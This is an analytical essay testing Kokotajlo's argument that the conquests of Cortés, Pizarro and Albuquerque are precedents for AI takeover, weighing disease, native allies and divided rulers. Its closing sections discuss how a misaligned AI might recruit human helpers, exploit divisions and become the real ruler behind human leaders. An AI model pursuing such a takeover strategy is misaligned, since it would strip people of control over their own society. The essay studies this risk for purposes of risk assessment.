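# What would play the part of epidemics, local allies and divided rulers in an AI takeover

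## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests and the three conditions

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human society against the wishes of most people, and people cannot reverse it. Writers on AI risk mostly discuss it as something that a misaligned AI might attempt, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts takeover among the challenges that would come with AI able to replace human researchers, since such AI could compress decades of technological development into years or months.

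In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The essay, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputes a common view that the AI would need such strength. Because the AI would start on a laboratory's computers, with little money and no army, gaining that strength seems to require almost magical technology. Kokotajlo thinks this view misunderstands how conquest works. His evidence is three commanders of the early sixteenth century, each of whom defeated societies far larger than the force he brought with him.

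The invaders had help in all three conquests. Epidemics killed a large part of the population in Mexico and Peru, and in every case some of the local people fought on the invaders' side while local rulers fought one another. We can learn about AI from this comparison only if we know what, if anything, would give an AI the same help.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, whose independent state was surrounded by Aztec territory. After several clashes their lords stopped the fighting and agreed to an alliance. On 8 November Cortés marched into Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital of more than 200,000 people. According to HistoryNet, 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors, porters, guides and cooks went with him. Six days later,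 by the dates in the University of Idaho's *Aztec Empire in 1519*, he arrested the emperor Moctezuma, and then tried to govern the city through him.

That arrangement lasted about seven months. In May 1520 Cortés had to leave 200 men on guard and march to the coast, because the governor of Cuba had sent a larger Spanish force to arrest him. He surprised and beat this force, took the survivors into his own army, and came back to a city in revolt. The Aztecs besieged the Spaniards in the palace, Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out. They lost roughly 800 to 1,200 of their own people, dead or captured, and some 4,000 Tlaxcalans.

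The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala, and smallpox spread through the region. By the final assault, which began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, according to Kokotajlo. Luis, in *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*, writes that a few thousand Spaniards were fighting by the end, alongside many times more Indigenous warriors. Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August, after a siege that lasted 75 days by Luis's count. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies who had made the victory possible.

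Kokotajlo's summary first names Tlaxcala after the retreat of 1520, but the alliance dates from September 1519, before the epidemic. It may also be wrong to think of the war as Cortés's. In a review of Matthew Restall's 2018 book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, published under the same title, Cañizares-Esguerra writes that every account since Cortés's own letter of 1520 has assumed that he led the conquest, and that Restall attacks this assumption. If Restall is right, "Cortés and his allies" may be a poor description of an overwhelmingly native army.

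### Peru, 1532 to 1572

An epidemic, probably smallpox, reached the Inca empire before any Spanish army did. Around 1527 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, went to war over the succession in 1529, and Atahualpa won in April 1532. The main fighting was over by the time Francisco Pizarro met Atahualpa that November, although Kokotajlo describes Pizarro as arriving in the middle of the plague and the civil war. Atahualpa had not yet had time to reunite the empire.

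Pizarro had 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. He said he came in peace, and on 16 November Atahualpa went to meet him in the town of Cajamarca. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, killed thousands of his attendants and took him prisoner. His army did not counterattack. Kokotajlo suggests that the strange weapons had frightened its soldiers and that they feared getting their emperor killed.

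The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom in gold for Atahualpa but executed him in 1533. The same year, they marched on the capital, Cuzco, with local allies and took it. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made their puppet ruler, later escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The conquerors also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish control to 1572, forty years after the ambush.

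### The Indian Ocean, 1506 to 1513

Afonso de Albuquerque's campaign is the least famous of the three, but it supports Kokotajlo's argument most. In 1506 Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, but his enemies also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more of it than he did. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513, which overstates his success, since he failed to take Aden that year. But he did take Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. At Malacca he had between 700 and 1,500 Portuguese, depending on the source, and several hundred auxiliaries against about 20,000 defenders.

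Kokotajlo writes that "Plague and civil war were not involved in Afonso's success". He is clearly right about plague, since the monsoon season at Goa killed a great many of the Portuguese. But the fight for Goa also shows that he is right about civil war only if the term is taken narrowly.

In February 1510 Albuquerque took Goa almost without resistance. Timoji, a local privateer, had told him that the garrison was weak and that the sultan of Bijapur, who held the city, had recently died and left a young, inexperienced heir. Timoji also supplied 2,000 men. But Bijapur then agreed a truce with its enemy and neighbour, the Vijayanagara empire, and could send 40,000 troops against the Portuguese, who fled the city at the end of May. By autumn the new sultan had left to fight Vijayanagara again. In November Albuquerque returned with 1,680 Portuguese and Timoji's support, and this time he kept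 the city. The two attempts differed in other ways, including the monsoon, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the truce. Still, the same commander, with a force of about the same size, lost Goa while his enemies were at peace with each other and retook it after they had resumed fighting.

So the Portuguese benefited from local allies and divided rulers, but not from epidemics. Their case is weaker evidence about takeovers than the two Spanish conquests, because Albuquerque wanted ports and never tried to overthrow an empire the size of the Inca one.

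### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his model, people obey a claimant partly because they expect others to obey him. Kokotajlo calls this a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the rest to do so. A claimant who wins one battle looks like a better bet, so some of the losers and onlookers join him and add their strength for the next battle, and he never has to face all his rivals at once. Kokotajlo opposes the model that treats power as a quantity each side holds, in which a newcomer with very little can win only through some god-like advantage.

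In coalition growth, each success wins an attacker new followers, who make the next success easier. Cortés's army, for example, began with about 500 men and grew into a force that Kokotajlo, in a comment below the published transcript of the talk, put at 98 per cent native allies. If conquest works like this, the attacker's initial strength relative to the defenders' is a poor guide to the outcome.

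The essay concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, despite four handicaps:

1. It has only a minuscule share of the world's resources and power. Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements, but neither kingdom put anything like its full strength into these wars.
2. Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill are better than the defenders', but not by much. Gunpowder was scarce, armoured men could still die, and Albuquerque's enemies had cannons.
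3. It starts with very little information. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and learned the rest on the way.
4. It is disunited. Cortés fought the army that came to arrest him, Pizarro fought his fellow conquerors, and rivals at home eventually cost Albuquerque his command.

Kokotajlo then applies each point to AI. Better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough for a takeover by an AI about as cunning relative to its opponents as Cortés was relative to his. It would not need self-replicating nanobots. He also doubts that the war would be between humans and robots. He imagines one group of humans with AI advisers defeating another group without them, and the advisers then turning out to be the real rulers.

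The argument is most open to attack on the second handicap. If the technological gap was in fact very wide, the American cases show only that a much stronger side can beat a larger one, which nobody disputes. Horses and steel were old technologies in Europe and Asia, but the armies of Mexico and Peru had never faced them. Kokotajlo replies with a thought experiment in which Cortés gives all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trains them to use it and sails away. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that something besides equipment made the difference. He offers a non-expert's guess that it was experience, since the Spaniards and Portuguese had dealt with unfamiliar societies before and their opponents mostly had not. Macmillan's textbook gives a more conventional list of causes, which are the boldness of the commanders, firepower, horses and divisions within the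 two empires.

Kokotajlo answers the charge that he cherry-picked his cases by pointing out that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that he looked for a third because the first two led him to expect one. That is a fair reply to the suggestion of pure luck, but the commanders shared weapons, habits and in part each other's example, so they are not three independent tests. He adds in the essay that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against their successes. When a listener asked about failures during the talk, he estimated that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Those expeditions never met an empire, so they are weak evidence about the odds of beating one, but they do show that small forces often failed.

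### What disease, allies and division did

To look for equivalents of the three conditions, one has to say what work each of them did for the conquerors.

Disease killed indigenous people and their leaders more than it killed Spaniards, many of whom had immunity from earlier exposure. Smallpox therefore killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. One victim was Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler who had helped to make the alliance. In Peru, deaths among the rulers weakened the state and also opened the succession that the two brothers then fought over. An epidemic can thus produce division, which makes it hard to attribute any outcome to one condition alone.

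Allies supplied manpower, as at the siege of Tenochtitlan, and knowledge. Their knowledge is easier to overlook, but it explains how the conquerors could begin with so little information. Timoji described the state of Goa's defences, and Chinese merchants told Albuquerque how many men the sultan of Malacca had. In this comparison, a local ally is any member of the society under attack who helps the attacker, knowingly or not. Unknowing help matters for AI because a person can help a computer system without any idea of what it is doing.

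Divisions among rulers prevented a joint defence in two ways. Sometimes rivalry kept leaders from cooperating, as when Bijapur's war with Vijayanagara drew its army away from Goa. In other cases one leader used the outsider against another, as the Tlaxcalan lords did when they joined Cortés against the Aztecs. The term "divided rulers" covers both.

### Counterparts, present and created

A counterpart to one of these conditions is anything that would help an AI in the same way, whether or not it looks like the original. Searching by resemblance can miss real counterparts and include false ones. For disease, it would turn up engineered viruses but miss a loss of communications, which might leave a government just as leaderless. It might also include a long and general power cut, which would be as disastrous for a modern country as a plague but would shut down the data centres on which the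 AI runs. Smallpox helped the conquerors because it mostly spared them. Allies, likewise, would be people who supply what the AI lacks, such as physical labour, money or access to machines, whether or not they are oppressed and longing for liberation.

All this assumes an attacker of moderate strength. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay on the same analogy, assumes, among other things, that no AI makes a quick and overwhelming advance and that the AIs have differing interests. An AI that did make such an advance could presumably do without allies, and we would learn little about it from the history of Mexico.

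The counterparts also differ in whether they exist yet. A condition is present if it already holds without any AI having brought it about, and created if an AI or some later event would first have to bring it about. When Cortés landed in 1519, the enmity between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs was already old, but smallpox had not yet arrived. By the time Pizarro arrived, both the epidemic and the civil war had already done damage. Some conditions are only partly present. The Tlaxcalans were enemies of the Aztecs before Cortés came, but they fought him first, and he still had to win them over. If people choose to give AI systems access to their money or computers, that access counts as present.

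The distinction affects how much a counterpart adds to the risk. If an AI can only gain power through a pandemic, its chance of success cannot be higher than the chance that the pandemic happens, and trying to start one might expose the AI before it had gained anything. An attacker doesn't have to create a condition that already exists, so it avoids that risk of exposure. But such a condition can end, as Albuquerque discovered when his enemies made their truce.

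Writers who take the comparison seriously have drawn three conclusions from it. Some think that disease and the disorder that followed it decided the American conquests, so an AI facing a healthy, functioning society would lack the conquerors' most important advantage. Others think that societies are usually divided, and that a capable outsider can nearly always find somebody willing to help it against somebody else. A third group thinks it hardly matters which conditions hold today, because a sufficiently capable AI would create the ones it needed or manage without them.

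## The view that disease and disorder decided the conquests

The most persistent critic of Kokotajlo's essay was Matthew Barnett, who was then summarising research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of work on AI safety. He argued in the comments that Europeans conquered the Americas because their diseases killed most of the inhabitants, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it.

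### Barnett's objection

Barnett took his history from popular books by Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann, and believed most historians agreed with them. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*, the companion site to a documentary about Diamond's book, gives the simplest version of the story, in which European germs killed an estimated 90 per cent of Native Americans and smallpox set off the Inca civil war before Pizarro arrived.

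Barnett contrasted the Americas with Africa, most of which Europeans failed to conquer until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. He attributed the difference to immunity, which Africans had and Native Americans lacked. He also imagined a small, technologically primitive tribe that was immune to a disease killing everyone else. The tribe could wait for its neighbours to die and then settle their land, and nobody would credit its strategy for this.

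If Barnett is right, the conquests show only that a well-organised group can take over a civilisation in complete disarray, which he accepted but found unsurprising. We learn little about AI from this unless advanced AI arrives in a society that is already collapsing, and he saw no particular reason to expect that. If a disaster caused such a collapse, the disaster would deserve more attention than the AI that took advantage of it. Barnett thought AI-made pandemics were worth studying as a danger in their own right, but he didn't think the case for this depended on small groups having won with slightly better weapons.

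Kokotajlo had two replies. The first was that Albuquerque won without help from disease. Barnett answered that Albuquerque mostly took trading ports, which is what one would expect if Europeans needed disease to conquer whole civilisations. Kokotajlo pointed out that Malacca was a state in its own right, with a far larger army than the Portuguese had. Neither persuaded the other much on this point, and Kokotajlo came to treat his second reply as the crux.

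### The 90 per cent argument

The second reply is arithmetic. Suppose a force with somewhat better technology and more experience can take over a region 10,000 times its size, about the ratio of Cortés's 500 men to a population of five million. If disease removes 90 per cent of the region's power, the attacker is still outmatched 1,000 to 1. A small AI that could win against those odds would be almost as worrying as one that could win at 10,000 to 1, so Kokotajlo thought his conclusion survived nearly intact.

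Barnett argued that a civilisation that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps far less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command is in ruins and it more or less stops being a civilisation. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90 per cent of the Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo could not, because the Incas would still have lacked the technology and the experience. Another reader suggested that Barnett was in effect assuming a loss of power of 99.9 per cent or more, and Barnett agreed that this was a fair summary. A loss of 99.9 per cent leaves odds of 10 to 1 against the invaders, and it would not be very surprising for a well-armed force to win at those odds.

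The disagreement is easier to see if we split the defenders' remaining power into two factors:

remaining ratio = 10,000 × (share of people who survive) × (effectiveness of each survivor, compared with before)

Kokotajlo assumes that the last factor stays close to 1. With 90 per cent dead, Barnett needs it to fall to about 1/100, and he gives several reasons why it would fall. A foreign enemy tends to unite people, whereas an epidemic is an internal threat and may divide them. The Aztecs and Incas had no germ theory, so they may have wasted much effort blaming each other or their gods. Many survivors were blind or otherwise disabled, and famine followed because the sick could not tend their crops. By contrast, he notes, Paraguay lost up to 90 per cent of its men in a war in the 1860s, but the survivors knew what had happened to them. These are good reasons to think the factor falls below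 1, but none of them brings it close to 1/100.

Both men's calculations also used a death rate that is probably far too high for the years of the conquest, as Kokotajlo noticed later in the exchange.

### How many people died in Mexico

The best evidence concerns the epidemic of 1520, though historians have fiercely disputed its severity. Francis Brooks claimed that it was mild, like European outbreaks of the time, and that the tales of devastation went back to a Franciscan friar, Motolinía, who wanted a parallel with the plagues of Egypt. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, checked this against the Spanish chronicles and the records in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He was half sympathetic to Brooks at first but came to disagree with him. The later chroniclers had not simply copied Motolinía, since he told one anecdote about smallpox and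 the soldier Bernal Díaz told five. Native annals, which seldom recorded an epidemic unless it was prolonged, often named 1520 as the year of the pox.

McCaa concludes that the share who died lay between a tenth and a half, perhaps near the middle. He traces the highest figure to a careless editor, who changed Motolinía's statement that half the people had died in some provinces to more than half in most provinces. One of Cortés's soldiers, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, put the loss at more than a quarter. A recent medical review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, puts deaths within six months at between a fifth and a third of the population, or 5 to 8 million people. The absolute numbers are much less certain than the shares. The review starts from a population of 25 million, while the estimates McCaa collected range from 4.5 to 30 million. Archaeology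 Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026) puts smallpox deaths in all the Americas at three to four million.

Losses of 90 per cent did occur, but over the whole century and only in some regions, such as the tropical lowlands. Two more great epidemics, in 1545 and 1576, contributed to them, as did forced labour and heavy tribute. The historian David S. Jones warns that talk of "no immunity" conflates a lack of protective genes, a lack of childhood exposure, and bodies weakened by the hunger and exhaustion that colonisation caused. If hunger and exhaustion were important, some of the deaths resulted from the conquest and can't explain it.

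With the lower death rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Share of people who die | Ratio left if survivors are as effective as before | Effectiveness per survivor that would bring the ratio down to 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 to 1 | 1/900 |
| 30% | 7,000 to 1 | 1/700 |
| 50% | 5,000 to 1 | 1/500 |
| 90% | 1,000 to 1 | 1/100 |

To bring the odds down to 10 to 1, Barnett has to assume that the Aztecs who survived smallpox had become hundreds of times less effective. But they held Tenochtitlan for 75 days against an army of at least 80,000, which people in that condition could not have done. The assumption of a 99.9 per cent loss therefore fails in the better documented of the two American cases.

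His underlying idea, that a disease can do more damage than the number of deaths suggests, has better support. In Spain smallpox was a childhood illness, and most adults had already had it. In Mexico it struck adults and children almost at once, so nobody was left to bring food and water to the sick, and many starved. McCaa shows how much nursing matters with an outbreak among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899. Of the 421 infected people who accepted nursing, 24 (6 per cent) died. In a smaller settlement that refused it, the death rate was 74 per cent.

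But the calculation is flawed for both sides because it compares a few hundred Spaniards with everyone else, and by Kokotajlo's own account of conquest Cortés never had to fight everyone else. At the final siege the two armies were similar in size, and most of the men in both were native. An epidemic that killed the same share of each army would not have changed the balance between them. To help Cortés, smallpox had to hurt his enemies more than his allies or make more people willing to join him.

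### When smallpox reached Mexico

Barnett was wrong to write that European diseases were already endemic when Cortés landed. According to McCaa, all historians agree that smallpox first reached central Mexico in April or May 1520, with the Spanish force that had come to arrest Cortés. By then Cortés had already been allied with the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, for at least seven months and had held the emperor Moctezuma prisoner for at least five. The disease moved slowly inland and reached Tenochtitlan only in September or October.

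The dates also give Barnett some support, however. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out before smallpox reached the city, and lost to them a year later, after the epidemic. This doesn't settle the question, because by then Cortés also had more Spaniards, many more allies and a small fleet of ships for the lake around the city.

Smallpox then hurt the Aztecs in at least two ways. First, it killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, who had led the victory in June and ruled for only eighty days. Brooks denied that he died of smallpox, but McCaa finds it given as the cause in several Nahuatl annals and in Spanish accounts that don't depend on Motolinía. His young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to raid the subject towns, as new Aztec rulers usually did to make sure of their obedience, and Cortés detached the towns one by one, often through diplomacy. Second, the disease weakened the army. Díaz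 recalled that the Spaniards entered Texcoco, an important town near the capital, without a fight in January 1521, partly because many of its warriors were still too ill to resist.

The timing of the deaths among Cortés's allies mattered. Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan ruler, lived long enough to persuade his people to stand by the Spaniards after their defeat in June, when the Aztecs were trying to rally the other states against them. If he had caught smallpox a few months sooner, Cortés might have lost the alliance. Instead, the epidemic gave Cortés a hold over his allies. He told the Spanish king that so many chieftains were dying that people asked him to choose their successors. This claim deserves some suspicion, because Cortés had no authority to appoint rulers and needed an excuse. But if it is even partly true, disease let an outsider choose the rulers of the peoples he depended on.

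Barnett also observed that only the Spaniards prospered after the war, while the allied peoples died in huge numbers along with the defeated. The allied armies were the obvious check on Spanish power once Tenochtitlan had fallen. Disease may therefore do more to explain why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico than to explain who won the siege. An AI that depended on human allies would also face allies who could check its power after a victory. Kokotajlo's argument is mostly about how the conquerors won, and less about how they stopped needing their allies.

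Medical writers tend to credit smallpox with most of Cortés's victory. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls it "the pivotal factor" but places the outbreak during the siege, although it had died down in the city several months earlier. McCaa quotes a military history that calls the victory "more political than military" and stresses the deaths of two kings and the tens of thousands of native troops on Cortés's side. Smallpox killed only one of those kings, and most of the political work had begun before it arrived. The epidemic was therefore an important help to a campaign already under way, but rather less important than Barnett claims.

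### The Inca succession

Barnett's argument about disorder is stronger for Peru, but his argument about disease is weaker. The usual account is that smallpox travelled ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor Huayna Capac. But McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez (2013), in *Why Blame Smallpox?*, call the documentary evidence for any smallpox epidemic in the region before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". It consists almost entirely of brief remarks in chronicles, few of which clearly state that the emperor died of smallpox. Some chroniclers wrote of fevers or measles. The Incas kept records on knotted cords rather than in writing, and many of the cords have probably been lost.

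In July 2026 geneticists reported in *Science* that they had found smallpox DNA in the bones of two of the 13 people they tested from Camarones 9, a cemetery in northern Chile, in the former Inca realm. The two were a woman in her early thirties and a man of about 20. The lineage of the virus had split from a European branch around 1296. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*, from a University of Minnesota centre that follows infectious diseases, describes the find as the first direct molecular evidence of the virus there in the early colonial period. The find doesn't establish what killed Huayna Capac, because the two people lived between 1492 and 1631. Written records put an outbreak on the northern Inca frontier by 1525, according to Scott's *Ancient Smallpox DNA Hidden in Two Chilean Mummies*, but the first outbreak in Chile that historians widely accept as smallpox was in 1561, so the two may well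 have been infected a generation after Pizarro. As allAfrica's *Can an Ancient Virus Be Brought Back to Life?* points out, the DNA also can't show who brought the virus to their community or whether it killed them.

The identity of the disease probably mattered very little to the collapse of Inca politics. The deaths of Huayna Capac and his heir led to the succession war, and at the same time provinces that the Incas had conquered by force began to rebel. Pizarro later allied with the factions that opposed Atahualpa. Any illness or pair of accidents that killed the emperor and his heir could have started this sequence.

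It is much less certain that a large part of the population had also died before 1532. Barnett cited losses of 60 to 90 per cent, but the firmest numbers come from after the conquest. R. Alan Covey, an archaeologist of the Incas, told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population fell by about half in some thirty years, and he blames forced labour, hunger and violence for part of the fall. Khrystyne Tschinkel, who reviewed the *Science* paper, finds it strange that archaeologists have not found the bodies of the millions said to have died. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, a medical review that favours disease as the explanation, puts the empire's population in 1532 at about ten million. If that is right, Pizarro's 168 men were still outnumbered about 60,000 to 1 after any earlier epidemic.

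Peru supports half of Barnett's view. The empire's disorder helped Pizarro a great deal, but two deaths in one family were enough to cause it. In an AI takeover, a counterpart to the Inca epidemic might be an event that removes or isolates a handful of leaders when nobody has settled who should replace them. Such an event would be both far less disastrous and more likely than the ruin of a society.

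### Kokotajlo's predictions

Barnett's criticism persuaded Kokotajlo for a while. He added a caveat to the essay, so that its conclusion about small forces held "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He had written the original after reading only Wikipedia articles, and he now set out to read proper histories. Before going far, he published his predictions of what he would find, with a probability for each, so that he couldn't later persuade himself that the books had agreed with him.

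Four of the predictions concerned disease:

| Prediction | Confidence | How Kokotajlo scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes |
| He would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| He would find written evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards keep control | 60% | Between unclear and no |
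| He would conclude that disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |

Kokotajlo defended the second answer by arguing that Cortés had in effect ruled Mexico for months before the epidemic, and that the revolt which ended this period need not have happened, since the Spaniards provoked it by massacring nobles at a festival while Cortés was away. He added that Cortés might have crushed the revolt anyway, and that the epidemic also hurt the Tlaxcalans and put a seemingly equally able man on the Aztec throne. After finishing what he called "three giant history books", he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct.

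Kokotajlo was unusually honest to publish his predictions first, but the results don't justify the withdrawal. On most of these points he was predicting his own later opinion, and he judged the results himself, using criteria that one reader called pretty vague. More importantly, a 10 per cent threshold is too low to decide the argument. If Cortés had a one-in-five chance without smallpox, Kokotajlo's prediction was right and Cortés probably still owed his victory to smallpox. The remark about the new emperor's ability also overlooks McCaa's point that he came to power too late to secure the subject towns. On the third prediction, Cortés's letter about appointing chieftains comes close to the evidence Kokotajlo was looking for, and Kokotajlo conceded that he might have forgotten the prediction by the time he reached the relevant chapters.

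Another reader objected that Kokotajlo had relied mainly on William Prescott's account of the two conquests, which dates from the 1840s. Historians of that period, the reader argued, did not reflect on their own point of view and lacked many of the documents we have now. The reader recommended Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and other recent work. Kokotajlo wanted to read them, but he suspected that books written to overturn a story might be more slanted than one written mainly to tell it.

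The objection has some force on disease in particular. The earliest Spanish report of smallpox in Mexico, by a judge who sailed with the expedition that brought it, was first printed in 1866, and the better text of Motolinía in 1903. Prescott may have seen other sources in manuscript, but he could not have used the century and a half of scholarship on native records that followed. The newer evidence mostly makes the epidemic look severe, but it doesn't change the order of events, on which Kokotajlo's best argument depends.

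### Plagues without conquerors

Kokotajlo also suggested a test outside the Americas. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, about the same as the higher estimates for Mexico in 1520. If losses on this scale usually leave a state unable to defend itself, small bands of outsiders should have seized European kingdoms afterward. He predicted that this had mostly not happened, though he admitted he hadn't studied the period. He seems to have been right. England and France both suffered heavy losses and were soon at war with each other again, under the same dynasties as before.

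This is fair evidence that mass death alone doesn't make a state collapse. But it differs from the American case, because plague also struck Europe's neighbours and no largely immune outsiders arrived. A reader suggested the sixth-century Plague of Justinian as a better case for Barnett, since it may have prevented the Roman Empire from reuniting, and later outbreaks may have helped the early Muslim conquests. Kokotajlo replied that no wandering band of a thousand men had taken over the Roman Empire. If plague did matter there, it shifted the balance between large powers.

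Barnett's comparison with Africa is awkward for the same reason. Disease mattered there too, because malaria killed Europeans until quinine gave them some protection. Kokotajlo pointed out that if illness kept Europeans out, their weapons and experience were never properly tested there, so their failure isn't evidence against his argument.

The Maya may be more informative. Smallpox spread from Mexico to the Yucatán and decimated a dense Maya population, but the Spaniards took far longer to subdue the Maya than the Aztecs. The reader who recommended Restall thought the Maya held out better because they were politically fragmented, with no single empire to topple. If so, an epidemic was of limited use to the Spaniards where they could not capture or replace a central ruler.

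### Whether arms would have been enough

The military historian Bret Devereaux offers an explanation that poses a problem for both men's arguments. In a blog post on why Europe came to dominate other regions, he argues that the conquest of the Americas had more causes than it needed. Disease, steel, horses, ocean-going ships and dense, disciplined formations of soldiers would each have given an Old World society military advantages likely to be overwhelming. Guns mattered less. A Roman legion or a Han Chinese army from fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. He describes Native American armies' military technology as thousands of years behind that of comparable Old World societies.

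If Devereaux is right, Barnett is wrong to treat disease as necessary, but Kokotajlo is also wrong to call the conquerors' technology only moderately better. Devereaux also writes that Portuguese warships were "functionally unbeatable" by anything else afloat in the Indian Ocean, so Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's main example of a victory without disease, may have had a decisive advantage at sea. Kokotajlo replied that he agreed technology was the main factor and had only added skill and experience to it.

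Some of the evidence supports Devereaux. After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo himself ranked horses first among the Spaniards' technologies and noted that the Aztecs never quite learned to use pikes against cavalry. But Devereaux is writing about what an Old World society could do with an army, and Cortés had a few hundred men. They had steel and horses in June 1520 and still lost most of their number escaping Tenochtitlan. In Peru, Manco Inca's rebels destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Superior arms made the Spaniards very hard to beat in the open and very attractive as allies, but did not allow so small a force to hold a hostile capital by itself.

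### What would settle the dispute

By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo had identified the crux as whether people would have allied with the conquerors, or obeyed them, to the same extent without an epidemic. Historians could investigate this in Mexico by listing the towns that changed sides in 1520 and 1521 and comparing the date of each change with the dates when smallpox arrived and the local ruler died. Chalco, whose lord died of smallpox, would be an obvious place to start. The evidence would strongly support Barnett's account if towns mostly changed sides after the disease had killed their rulers, and would support Kokotajlo's if towns that had long resented the Aztecs joined Cortés whether or not smallpox had reached them. Guatemala could serve as a second case because a Maya chronicle presented in Virginia Tech's *Mayan Experience With Smallpox* covers the years before and after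 the Spaniards arrived in 1524.

For Peru, the first evidence needed is human remains that carry the smallpox virus and are securely dated to before 1532. They would show that smallpox arrived before Pizarro, and finding many of them across several provinces would suggest that it had killed enough people to matter. Shigeki Nakagome, the senior author of the *Science* paper, wants to test more remains from the period, though mainly to find out which strains came over and when.

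The reader who had summarised the 90 per cent dispute proposed a survey of civilisations that lost that share of their people. Kokotajlo doubted that there were enough of them, or that anyone could measure their power afterwards. Losses of a fifth to a half are much more common and closer to what happened in Mexico. A useful survey would record whether each society's ruler and heir survived and whether an outsider spared by the disease was nearby. It would also need to include societies that nobody conquered, since we can't learn how often a stricken empire survives from fallen empires alone.

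## The view that a divided society is the ordinary case

Kokotajlo accepted Barnett's point that Cortés and Pizarro had needed disorder, but he thought this kind of disorder was common. He wrote that the important thing was finding local factions willing to help them overthrow the dominant power. He granted that recruiting allies might have been harder in a healthy population, though he didn't think this was obvious. Ordinary civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers also produce people who will side with an outsider.

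One reader added a case from India. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company conspired with Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler. Mir Jafar changed sides at the battle of Plassey with a large part of that army, and within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Clive succeeded without an epidemic, but he needed a general who wanted the throne. Unlike Cortés, however, the company was not a newcomer, since it had traded in India for well over a century.

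### Conquest as diplomacy

Kokotajlo opposes what he calls "The China Argument". It holds that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than any person before it could. He thinks this reasoning leads people to underestimate the danger. His example is a report in which Joe Carlsmith gave a misaligned AI only a 40 per cent chance of taking over, even if it had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage.

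In Kokotajlo's model of conquest as diplomacy, a conqueror only has to beat or win over the next opponent. He adds that rivals can become allies whether or not they fight first.

Kokotajlo also tried to measure how surprising the conquests were. From a list of the Spaniards' equipment, he would have guessed that they could beat a force ten times their size, yet they defeated empires about 10,000 times their size. A reader replied that a multiplier was the wrong way to measure this. The richest people in the world are good enough to stay at the top of a business that can grow as large as the world allows, without being a million times cleverer or luckier than average. In a world 1,000 times bigger, they would be roughly 1,000 times richer. Conquest may work the same way: once an attacker's advantage passes some threshold, the size of his conquests depends mostly on how many people there are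 to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed and dropped the multiplier.

### A worked example of coalition growth

An invented example shows how such a threshold works. Suppose an empire rules ten towns with 10,000 warriors each, and an outsider arrives with 500 soldiers. All the towns want to be rid of the empire, but they expect terrible punishment if a revolt fails, so each waits until the outsider's side reaches a certain size. The first town hates the empire so much that it will join a force of 500. The second waits for 10,000, the third for 20,000, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for 90,000.

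The first town joins and brings the coalition to 10,500. That is enough for the second, which brings it to 20,500, and that is enough for the third. In the end all ten have joined. Small changes to the starting numbers give very different results:

| Outsider's soldiers | Size at which the second town joins | Towns that join | Final coalition | Outsider's share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,500 | 0.5% |
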